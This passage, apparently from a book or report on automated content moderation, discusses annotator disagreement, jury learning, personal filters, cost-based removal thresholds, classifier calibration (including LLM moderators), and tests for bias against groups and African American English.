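Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used the data from Kumar and colleagues to estimate the effect on users. Each respondent had also said whether a comment should be allowed or removed, or whether the decision depended on context. After adjusting for other traits, Chen and Lee found that women wanted to remove 33 percent of comments and men 30 percent. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39 percent, Black respondents 35 percent and Hispanic respondents 33 percent, all more than white respondents. Women and Asian respondents did not find the comments more toxic than men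 and white respondents did. They seem to have had a lower threshold for removal, which a question about toxicity alone would not have revealed.

Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, the simulation picked one team member who had rated it and applied that person's decision. They calculated how much less toxic the remaining comments were, as rated by each group, and repeated this 2,000 times for each mix of moderators. When the share of men on the team rose from 10 to 90 percent, the reduction in toxicity as rated by women fell from 22.5 to 12 percent.

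A team that mirrored the American population did not protect everyone equally. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6 and 13.5 percent, in all four of the realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users had a reduction of 9.3 to 11.4 percent, compared with 14 to 18 percent for others. LGB users got the same reduction as others only when LGB people made up about 40 percent of the team, far above their share of the population.

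The method may produce part of this result. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the Black moderator who decides on a comment may also be the only Black person whose toxicity rating counts in the result. That overlap would make moderators appear to protect their own group. But Chen and Lee found the same general pattern when a majority of five moderators decided, using a model to estimate the decisions of people who had not rated the comment. LGB users then needed about 70 percent of the moderator places to reach parity.

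The result adds to Kumar and colleagues' work but doesn't independently confirm it, since both use the same ratings. The raters were also not professional moderators applying a rulebook. And the measure doesn't count harmless posts that are removed, so it can't show which team would moderate best overall. The result does make proportional representation look like a weak remedy. If the majority decides each case, a group with 10 percent of the seats can lose every vote on which it disagrees with everyone else.

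### Carelessness, ambiguity and moral difference

A platform needs to know why annotators disagree before it decides how to handle the disagreement. An annotator may have clicked without reading. The text may be unclear, as when a remark about a brick means different things in different threads. Or annotators may understand the text the same way and disagree about whether it is acceptable. A platform can improve its labels by discarding careless ratings, but if it also discards moral objections, it only makes the labels look more certain.

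The standard check for careless annotators is to mix in questions with known answers, as Jigsaw did. This works if the answers are obvious, but if the "known" answer is someone's judgement about whether a borderline joke is toxic, an attentive annotator who disagrees will fail the test.

Statistical methods can pick out annotators whose answers don't fit everyone else's. One method, MACE, estimates how often each annotator answers at random. It assumes that each item has one correct label, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can look careless. Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, assumes instead that each group of annotators has its own correct label. Someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with the rest of their own group then looks reliable. In simulations, NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with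 0.58 for MACE. However, sincere dissent within a group still looks like carelessness, as when a Black annotator disagrees with most other Black annotators.

An ambiguous comment usually divides annotators within every group. One way to check whether ambiguity explains a disagreement is to show annotators the rest of the conversation and see whether their ratings converge. Another is to test whether annotators' demographic details help predict the disagreement. If they don't, the wording is a more likely cause than a difference between groups. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) describes models that predict disagreement from the text alone or from the text plus demographic details. Adding those details improved the predictions significantly.

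Even then, a model given annotators' demographic details may do better simply because it has more inputs. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) describes a way to rule this out, which is to shuffle the details among the annotators and train the model again. Only the amount by which the model does better with the real details than with the shuffled ones counts as evidence that groups judge differently.

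People who disagree about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive often point to the same words. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers also highlighted the words that justified their label. In 42.6 percent of the test posts on which workers disagreed, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. For these posts, the researchers compared the highlights of each pair of workers who had chosen different labels. In 58 percent of the pairs, the words highlighted by both made up at least half of the words highlighted by either. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

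These workers seem to have noticed the same thing, which careless readers would be unlikely to do, but drawn the line between offence and hate in different places. The highlights don't show why they drew it differently. Muhumuza and colleagues had three annotators per post and no information about who they were, so could not tell a cultural difference from a personal one.

### Keeping the whole distribution

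The simplest alternative to a majority vote is to train the model on the share of annotators who chose each label. If two annotators call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the training label is 67 percent hateful and 33 percent offensive. Perspective's labels already worked in a similar way.

Muhumuza and colleagues found that training a model on the split among annotators, instead of on the majority label, helped little on contested posts. On posts that divided annotators between hate and offence, a model trained on majority labels was right 59.5 percent of the time and one trained on the split was right 60.5 percent, an insignificant difference. The model trained on the split was less confident when it was wrong, which could help a platform decide which posts to send to a person. But accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the majority label, so a model that had learned the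 dissenter's view would have been scored as wrong for giving it.

A distribution also shows how many people objected but not who they were. In the example of the funeral jokes, the platform would know that 20 percent of annotators called each joke toxic. It would still have to decide whether 20 percent is enough, and whether it matters that all the objectors belonged to the group in the joke.

### Modelling each annotator

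Another method predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, based on that person's past ratings and those of people who rated similarly. Gordon and colleagues built such a model using the data from Kumar and colleagues. On the scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier's prediction of an individual rater's score was off by 0.90 on average. A model given only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which the full model reduced to 0.65.

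*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of this kind on 46 English datasets. The more a person disagreed with others, the less accurately the methods predicted that person's ratings. The amount of data a person had contributed made no significant difference, so asking dissenters for more ratings may not be enough. The average effect was small, but it works against the people whose views these methods are supposed to preserve.

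The platform still has to turn many predictions into one decision. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs. It did worse than the majority-vote model on contested posts, although its wrong predictions had lower confidence. They acknowledge that the final averaging can remove the influence of the minority's predictions. A platform that counts every simulated annotator equally is taking the same majority vote with more computing power.

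A platform could give some annotators more say on some comments. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) proposes predicting the ratings of the group that a text may harm. The two members' opinion would then decide the label for the funeral jokes. This requires the platform to identify the targeted group correctly, and to accept that the group should decide even when its members disagree.

### Choosing a jury

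Jury learning, the method that Gordon and colleagues propose, makes the choice of voices explicit. It works as follows:

1. Annotators label comments and answer questions about themselves, such as their race, gender and politics.
2. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating of any new comment.
3. Whoever runs the system specifies a jury, for example twelve seats with six women and six men, of whom three are Black.
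4. For each new comment, the software fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many different juries of the same composition.
5. The median jury's result is the verdict.

The jurors never see the comment, so a verdict is a prediction of what people like them would say. The jury's composition can also change with the subject. For example, a site could reserve four seats for women when a comment responds to an article about women's rights.

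Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, mainly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network. In the 16 designs they could analyse, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times. On average, 13.6 percent of the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's. Differences were more common on comments that the annotators had disagreed about.

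The 13.6 percent figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the comparison was with another kind of model rather than with a jury that matched the original annotators. Some verdicts may have changed because the models differed. The changed verdicts were also not necessarily better. The study shows that moderators will choose a different mix of jurors when asked, and that the choice can affect a noticeable number of posts.

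Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to pick the jury, and that an operator who selects racist jurors, on purpose or by accident, will get a racist classifier. A company could also blame an unpopular removal on "the jury" even though it chose the jurors itself. The researchers recommend that organisations publish the jury's composition, let outsiders try other juries and allow people to challenge the selection, as lawyers can in an American court. They also suggest that a community could agree on its jury together, though someone would still have to decide who belongs to the community and gets a say.

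The method is also limited to the people in the dataset and to what they disclosed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several datasets that record annotators' backgrounds, including an Indonesian one that covers disability, religion and presidential vote. HateXplain doesn't record this information, so nobody can use it to select a jury by group. Collecting the information also creates a risk, since a leak could reveal an annotator's sexuality or politics.

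### Asking the people affected

A platform can also recruit annotators from the groups a rule is meant to protect. This provides real judgements rather than predicted ones, along with knowledge that outsiders may lack, such as when a slur is being used in a friendly way. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend this approach for content about LGBTQ people and religious and racial minorities.

They also warn that the work would expose people to threats and slurs against themselves, often for low pay. As a minimum, they call for fair pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support. Without these protections, a platform would be improving its classifier by giving its most distressing work to the people whom the abuse already hurts most.

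A few annotators also cannot speak for everyone who shares their identity. Sap and colleagues found that Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in their judgements of African American English, so a platform that wants annotators who understand the dialect should test for that directly rather than infer it from race. The platform must also decide which groups count as affected. If a preacher posts that gay marriage is a sin, gay readers are the likely targets, but removing the post would affect religious users too, and the two groups may want opposite labels.

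Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues conclude more broadly that online communities should choose their biases deliberately so that moderation reflects their own users. This suits a support forum whose members want strict rules, but it is harder to apply to a platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the supposed community has most of the same disagreements as the society around it.

### Letting users set their own filters

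If people disagree about what they want to read, each person could have a separate filter. The simplest kind is a slider that sets the score at which a classifier hides a comment. Kumar and colleagues tested this idea by finding the best Perspective threshold for each participant. Average accuracy rose from 0.37 with one threshold for everyone to 0.68 with personal thresholds, which they report as an 86 percent improvement.

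The accuracy gain from personal thresholds would look smaller on new comments, because the researchers fitted each person's threshold to the same 20 or so ratings that they used to measure accuracy. The shared threshold was also a weak baseline, because they had not chosen it for accuracy. Their figures imply that people wanted to hide only about a third of the comments, so a filter that hid nothing would apparently have been right about two-thirds of the time. For 21.6 percent of participants, the best setting was to flag everything. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less than personal ones, and for some traits not at all.

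A slider also can't correct a classifier that ranks comments wrongly. Someone who enjoys swearing but hates racist jokes will find that lowering the threshold removes more of both. Filters written in plain language may do better. In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) built a tool in which users describe what they want to catch and label a few examples. A large language model then applies the description to new comments, and when users report mistakes, the tool suggests changes to the wording. In a three-week trial, all ten YouTube creators made working filters for their comment sections, and six kept using the tool or wanted to. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small, and volunteers who run their own channels are not typical users.

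Personal filters work well for matters of taste, such as swearing, but do much less about harm to other people. If a stranger posts a woman's home address and invites others to attack her, hiding the post from her own screen leaves it visible to potential attackers. When participants in Kumar and colleagues' study didn't want to see a comment themselves, they wanted it removed for everyone 70 percent of the time. Yet 30 percent of participants would not have removed any of the comments they saw.

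The platform still makes value choices because it sets the default, which users keep if they never open the settings. A YouTube creator's filter is personal only for the creator, since it decides what the whole audience can read.

### The case for one standard

Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral, because people disagree about the limits of acceptable speech and those limits change. That is a good reason to distrust a company that presents its labels as objective, but a platform could accept the argument and still apply one standard to everyone.

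A common standard lets people know the rules before they post. If the jury changed with the subject, the same sentence might be allowed under one article and forbidden under another, and the writer would have to guess who was judging it. A common standard also helps with appeals, because a user can argue much more easily that a post did not break a published rule than that a simulated jury of twelve should have reached a different verdict.

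The meaning of disagreement between annotators depends on what they are asked to do. Kumar and colleagues asked people for their own opinions, so two honest annotators could give opposite answers without either being wrong. If a platform instead asks annotators to apply a detailed written rule, opposite answers show that someone has misread the rule or that the rule is unclear. The platform can then retrain the annotators or rewrite the rule. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models predict people's answers better when those people agree, which gives platforms a practical reason to reduce disagreement.

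Detailed instructions do not eliminate bias, however. Sap and colleagues note that researchers have found bias against African American English even in some datasets whose annotators had detailed definitions. Written rules also let the people who write them, rather than the annotators, decide what counts as toxic. If nobody from the religious minority has a say in whether the rules allow jokes about its funerals, its views will have no more influence on the labels than before, even if annotators apply the rules with perfect consistency.

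The arguments for a common standard are strongest when a platform removes a post for everyone, because the author loses the audience and nobody else can choose to read it. They are much weaker when the decision affects only what one reader sees. A platform could therefore use one published rule for removals, written with the people it affects, and leave swearing and rudeness to personal filters. It should also keep the individual ratings along with the merged labels, so that it can find out later which group of raters has been outvoted.

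## How a threshold trades wrongful removal against missed abuse

Even after a platform has settled its rule and collected its labels, the classifier only scores each new post, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies removal. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts, and a higher one does the reverse. Unless the classifier separates abusive posts from harmless ones perfectly, the right threshold depends on how bad wrongful removal is compared with missed abuse.

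### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule. Let C_fp be the cost of removing an acceptable post (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of leaving up a violation (a false negative). If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Removal is at least as good when

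(1 − p) × C_fp ≤ p × C_fn,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is relative to a miss. If the two are equally bad, the platform should remove any post that is at least 50 percent likely to be a violation. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses an example in which a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.25.

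A platform could also try to change the balance of errors by training on a different mix of good and bad posts. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that this has little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers, which is a reason to adjust the threshold instead.

By the same rule, any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a wrongful removal and the harm of a miss, even if the company has never discussed one. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.99 implies 99 times. Meta's 2025 plan to require more confidence before removing posts meant raising this ratio. If the threshold had gone from 0.8 to 0.95 (invented numbers), the ratio would have risen from 4 to 19.

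A single ratio won't suit every decision. Missing a death threat is worse than missing an insult, so the threshold for threats should be lower. Wrongly demoting a post is usually less serious than wrongly deleting it, so a platform can demote on weaker evidence. Wrongful removal harms a post's author and missed abuse harms its target, but the company that sets the threshold may care most about advertisers or fines.

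### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists accept or reject hypotheses on evidence that never fully proves them, so they must decide how much evidence is enough based on how serious a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Similarly, a platform that removes a post accepts the claim that the post breaks a rule, and its threshold determines how much evidence it requires.

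Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities and leave the choice to whoever has to act. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine.

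Perspective roughly followed Jeffrey's division of labour, since it supplied a score and each site chose what to do with it. When a tool returns only "safe" or "unsafe", its makers have already picked the cutoff for their customers.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.86 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.86, which also requires a judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. One can answer that being 86 percent confident is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's later defenders have failed to refute either Jeffrey or the philosopher Isaac Levi, who objected that the argument is ambiguous between deciding what to believe and deciding how to act.

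Platforms can't escape the argument this way, because removing a post is an action. Even if Jeffrey is right, someone has to weigh wrongful removals against missed abuse, though the policy staff who answer for the rules can do this instead of the engineers. The engineers still have to vouch for the score, because if 0.86 doesn't mean an 86 percent probability, the policy staff can weigh the errors carefully and still choose the wrong threshold.

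### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if scores are calibrated, so that about 70 percent of posts scored 0.7, for example, are violations. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on data that was half toxic. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on that data, and that 7 percent of toxic comments and 3 percent of acceptable ones score about 0.7 (invented numbers). Among 5,000 comments of each kind, 350 toxic and 150 acceptable ones would get that score, so 70 percent of the comments with that score would be toxic.

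Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 200, or 2 percent, are violations. If 7 percent of the violations and 3 percent of the other 9,800 comments score about 0.7, that score covers 14 violations and 294 other comments. Violations therefore make up about 4.5 percent of the 308 comments with that score.

The general method is to convert the score to odds (here 7 to 3) and multiply them by the site's ratio of violations to acceptable posts (here 1 to 49). The table shows the result for several scores.

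| Score calibrated on half-toxic data | Chance of a violation at 2% prevalence | Chance of a violation at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 4.5% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 7.5% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 92% |

Suppose a site with 2 percent prevalence considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss, and therefore sets its threshold at 0.8. It will remove posts that have only a 7.5 percent chance of breaking the rule, which makes sense only if a miss is about 12 times as bad as a wrongful removal. To apply its four-to-one ratio, the site would need a threshold of about 0.995.

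This calculation assumes that toxic and acceptable comments on the site get the same spread of scores as those in Jigsaw's dataset, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A site can avoid the assumption by labelling a random sample of its own comments at each score level and counting the violations. It should do this separately for comments that users have reported, since violations are probably more common among them.

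LLM moderators have calibration problems too. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose LLMs and four dedicated moderation models on about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of a model's odds by a fixed number, cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best divisor was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B, which lowers a confidence of 99 percent to about 85 percent for OLMo and 62 percent for Llama.

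However, Hu fitted the correction to a test set in which half the items were harmful, so a platform that copied it would have the same problem as with Perspective. The platform would need to fit the correction to its own posts.

Good calibration also doesn't make a classifier useful. If 2 percent of posts are violations, a program that gives every post a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish violations from other posts. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, yet it missed 54 percent of the harmful texts. By contrast, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate moderation models it tested, but their confidence was less reliable.

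Llama had the opposite fault to OLMo. It missed only 8 percent of harmful texts but flagged 85 percent of harmless ones. One might expect these error rates if someone had judged wrongful flags to be far worse than missed abuse for OLMo, and the reverse for Llama, though probably nobody did. Small details of the prompt can also change which error a model makes more often. In a further test of four models on three benchmarks, Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", and the more common error switched in four of the 12 combinations. The models are mostly small and no longer new, so the strongest current ones may do better.

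Hu also calculated which model's errors would do the least total harm at different levels of prevalence. OLMo did best when at most 5 percent of content was harmful, because it raised few false alarms and there was little to miss. But its error rates imply that if 200 of 10,000 posts were violations, it would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 960 acceptable posts. If a missed violation and a wrongful flag were equally bad, removing nothing would be better than using any of Hu's general-purpose models at their default settings. Their false alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts, since one of the benchmarks contains harmless texts designed to look dangerous. A platform could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold.

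### When the model changes but the threshold doesn't

A threshold that suits one version of a model may not suit the next. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and warned users that scores might change without an announcement. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The dataset's creators had scored its roughly 100,000 prompts with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and her colleagues rescored the same prompts with Perspective in February 2023, the number above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

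They also rescored text from 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of output classed as toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is the least toxic, although its text had not changed.

A site that kept its threshold at 0.5 could have ended up stopping far fewer comments, as if it had chosen to give more weight to avoiding wrongful removals. That may have been an improvement, since developers retrain such models partly to correct weaknesses and biases, and many of the high scores from 2020 may have been mistakes. Rescoring the same text shows that the scores changed, but not which version of the model was right.

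Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore all the earlier models if the results have changed. A platform could do the same with its own labelled posts, which would also show whether the new scores are better and where the threshold should now be. The same check would work for an LLM moderator that another company runs.

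### Equally accurate models, different removals

Chance also affects which posts a platform removes. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. For 34 percent of the test texts, at least two of these versions disagreed. On average, any two versions disagreed on 8.3 percent of the texts.

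For a platform that replaces one version with another, the 8.3 percent figure is more informative. The 34 percent figure includes texts on which 34 versions agreed and only one differed, and it can only rise as researchers add versions. The test sets were hard, with the reference model getting between 58 and 83 percent of their texts right, so disagreement may be rarer on everyday comments.

Ambiguity explains only part of the disagreement, since the versions also disagreed on some texts where human annotators had all agreed. They also disagreed more often on texts targeting some groups than others.

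Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin, and argue that it violates freedom of expression and fair procedure. The comparison is imperfect because chance affects which version of a classifier like theirs a company trains, but once deployed, that version gives the same text the same verdict each time.

The cost rule doesn't address their complaint, because it treats two versions that make the same number of each type of error as equally good, even if they wrong different people. Gomez and colleagues argue that a model's avoiding an error elsewhere doesn't make a wrongful removal less harmful. If they are right, a platform can't justify a particular removal by citing the model's average accuracy, but it could train several versions and have a person decide the cases where they disagree.

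### Asking people to weigh the errors

The cost rule doesn't specify who should set the ratio. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 160 social media users, including those in a pilot, about how a fictional platform had handled 40 tweets. Half of them could choose any number to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a decision, with twice the number meaning twice the strength. The researchers then rescaled the answers to run from −100 to 100.

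| Decision | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Leaves up a harmless post | 36.32 |
| Flags a hateful post | 18.15 |
| Leaves the decision to a human moderator | −4.82 |
| Flags a harmless post | −16.69 |
| Misses a hateful post | −28.08 |

Participants therefore considered missed hate worse than a wrongful flag. The paper's discussion states the opposite, contradicting its own figures. Lammerts (2022) interprets the figures correctly in *Value-Sensitive Rejection of Machine Learning Predictions for Hate Speech Detection*, a thesis on the same survey.

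If only the two error ratings count, the threshold is 16.69 / (16.69 + 28.08), or 0.37. But this calculation gives correct decisions no value, and participants valued them highly, especially when the platform left harmless posts alone. If those ratings also count, flagging a harmless post scores 16.69 + 36.32 = 53.01 points lower than leaving it up, and missing a hateful post scores 28.08 + 18.15 = 46.23 points lower than flagging it. The threshold then rises to 53.01 / (53.01 + 46.23), or 0.53.

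Both results are well below 0.8, but they are weak evidence about what the public wants. Only 68 people used this scale in the main study, and nearly all the participants were in their twenties. The researchers also didn't select targets of hate speech or people whose posts had been wrongly removed, and either group might weigh the errors differently.

### Sending uncertain posts to human reviewers

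Participants disliked waiting for a human decision much less than they disliked either error. Lammerts and colleagues use this finding in a method they call value-sensitive rejection, where "rejection" means setting aside the classifier's prediction and passing the post to a person. The method uses people's ratings to calculate how confident the classifier must be for the platform to accept its prediction.

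The cost rule can also cover human review. Suppose that a wrongful removal costs 4, a miss costs 1 and a review costs 0.4 (invented numbers), and that reviewers are always right. Automatic removal has a lower expected cost than review if (1 − p) × 4 is less than 0.4, or p is above 0.9. Leaving the post up without review has a lower expected cost than review if p is below 0.4. The platform now has two thresholds instead of one at 0.8, and a person decides every case between 0.4 and 0.9.

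Lammerts and colleagues tested their method on three hate speech classifiers. With all five ratings included, the best policy was to accept almost every classifier decision. They then set the value of correct decisions to zero, because users may expect a platform to get things right. The best policy then sent between 20 and 32 percent of posts to human reviewers, and accuracy on the rest rose from about 85 to 93 percent. The amount of human review therefore depended heavily on a value judgement about whether to count correct decisions as valuable.

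When the researchers tested the classifiers on tweets from a different dataset, the best policy sent at least 98 percent of them for human review. The classifiers made so many high-confidence mistakes on unfamiliar data that automation was hardly worth using. The researchers acknowledge that the survey left out the harm to moderators from reading hate speech.

Human review helps most when a model is less confident about the posts it gets wrong. When Hu set aside the half of the texts each model was least confident about, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3 to 8.4 percent, but OLMo still got 24.7 percent of the remaining texts wrong. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence.

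Even with a good model, a platform with 10,000 posts a day would need 5,000 human reviews a day to follow that policy. Posts that the model gets wrong with high confidence would still not reach a reviewer. To find those, the platform has to rely on appeals and user reports, or have people check a random sample of the model's most confident decisions.

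## Testing for unequal errors between groups

A platform can check a random sample of decisions to estimate how often its classifier makes mistakes, but the overall error rate doesn't show which groups those mistakes affect most. Two classifiers could each flag 1 percent of acceptable posts, one at random and the other mostly when a post mentions gay people. Many researchers don't check for this difference. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies of automated hate speech detection, only 35.7 percent of which fully reported an analysis of bias or fairness.

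The same classifier often wrongly flags posts by or about a group's members (over-enforcement) and misses attacks on them (under-enforcement).

### How a group's name comes to predict toxicity

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) found that 57.4 percent of the 868 comments containing the word in the same dataset were labelled toxic, compared with 9.6 percent of all comments in the test set that Dixon and colleagues drew from the same source.

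A model can easily match such labels by raising the score whenever "gay" appears. To learn that the word is harmless, the model needs plenty of harmless comments that contain it, and its training data had few. This can happen even if every label is correct. Prejudiced annotators could make the problem worse. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were, so outsiders can't tell how much prejudice contributed.

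Whether such a bias is unfair depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, its users will find it hard to discuss gay people. Dixon and colleagues also describe a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. On that site, the same bias gets comments containing "gay" published sooner than others.

### Dialect

A classifier can also learn to penalise the way a group speaks. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two sets of tweets labelled by crowd workers. They used software to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English or in "white-aligned" English, the variety associated with white Americans. Tweets that were more likely to be in African American English were also more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one dataset (a correlation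 of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). Classifiers trained on these labels then made the following errors, putting tweets in categories that annotators had not chosen for them.

| Training data | Wrongly classed as | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The second classifier was also more likely to miss violations in white-aligned English. Among tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, it classified 30.5 percent of those in white-aligned English as normal, compared with 4.2 percent of those in African American English.

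Accuracy did not reveal this. The first classifier correctly labelled 94.3 percent of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5 percent of the others. Together with the false positive rate, the 94.3 percent figure implies that at most about 12 percent of the African American English tweets in the test had a label other than "offensive", so errors on the acceptable ones barely affected accuracy for the group. The dataset's creators had collected tweets by starting from a list of hate speech terms, which is a poor way to sample ordinary speech.

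When Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets, those in African American English were more than twice as likely to be classified as offensive or abusive. In a smaller collection from users who had stated their race, tweets by Black users were 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison shows bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. The researchers state this assumption in a footnote and say that checking it would require a deep understanding of social norms around swearing.

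An experiment with 1,351 tweets gives better evidence that the labels themselves were unreliable. In 42.5 percent of the ratings of tweets in African American English, workers judged that the tweet could offend somebody. This fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

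Later work mostly supports the finding. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and every classifier flagged African American English at substantially higher rates. It is less clear what the classifiers react to. According to Sap and colleagues, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, at 95 percent. A platform that bans all swearing could defend the second score, but not a higher score for the dialect's grammar. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of grammar and word choice. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six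 tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews. After controlling for grammar and meaning, most of the tools were still biased against expressions from the dialect.

### Four kinds of test

Template tests put the names of different groups into the same sentences. Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 examples this way, half of them toxic, from patterns such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". The group's name doesn't affect whether the sentence is toxic, so if a classifier makes more errors for one name than another, the name is responsible. But few people write such simple sentences, and the test covers only the names on its list, so it would omit comments about "same-sex marriage" unless somebody had thought to add that phrase.

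Functional tests check one skill at a time. The best known is HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues, which includes cases of negation, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate and often repeat its words). *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective did better on HateCheck than research models but had significant trouble with all three. Perspective over-flagged some groups occasionally, but not systematically. Engineers can use a functional test to see what to fix, but it can find only the failures its designers anticipated. HateCheck doesn't cover dialects or implicit hate, which insults a group through stereotypes or insinuation rather than slurs.

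A third method compares the scores of two texts that differ only in the group named. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifiers that treat "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. Nobody has to label the texts, because the measure is the difference between the scores. The method also works with the names of individual people. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

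However, swapping the group can change a text's meaning. "Get back in the kitchen, woman" is a sexist insult, but with "man" it is just odd, so a good classifier should score the two differently. Paired texts also don't measure how well a classifier detects attacks that never name their target.

The remaining option is to test on real posts. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels alongside *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). For 450,000 of them, crowd workers also marked which groups were mentioned, including mentions that a list of group names would miss. Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on templates. But real posts are expensive to label, and even a huge collection contains few comments about small groups. This one had only 2,499 about transgender people. Annotators' mistakes,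 including any bias against a dialect, also carry over into the test.

### Measuring a shift in scores

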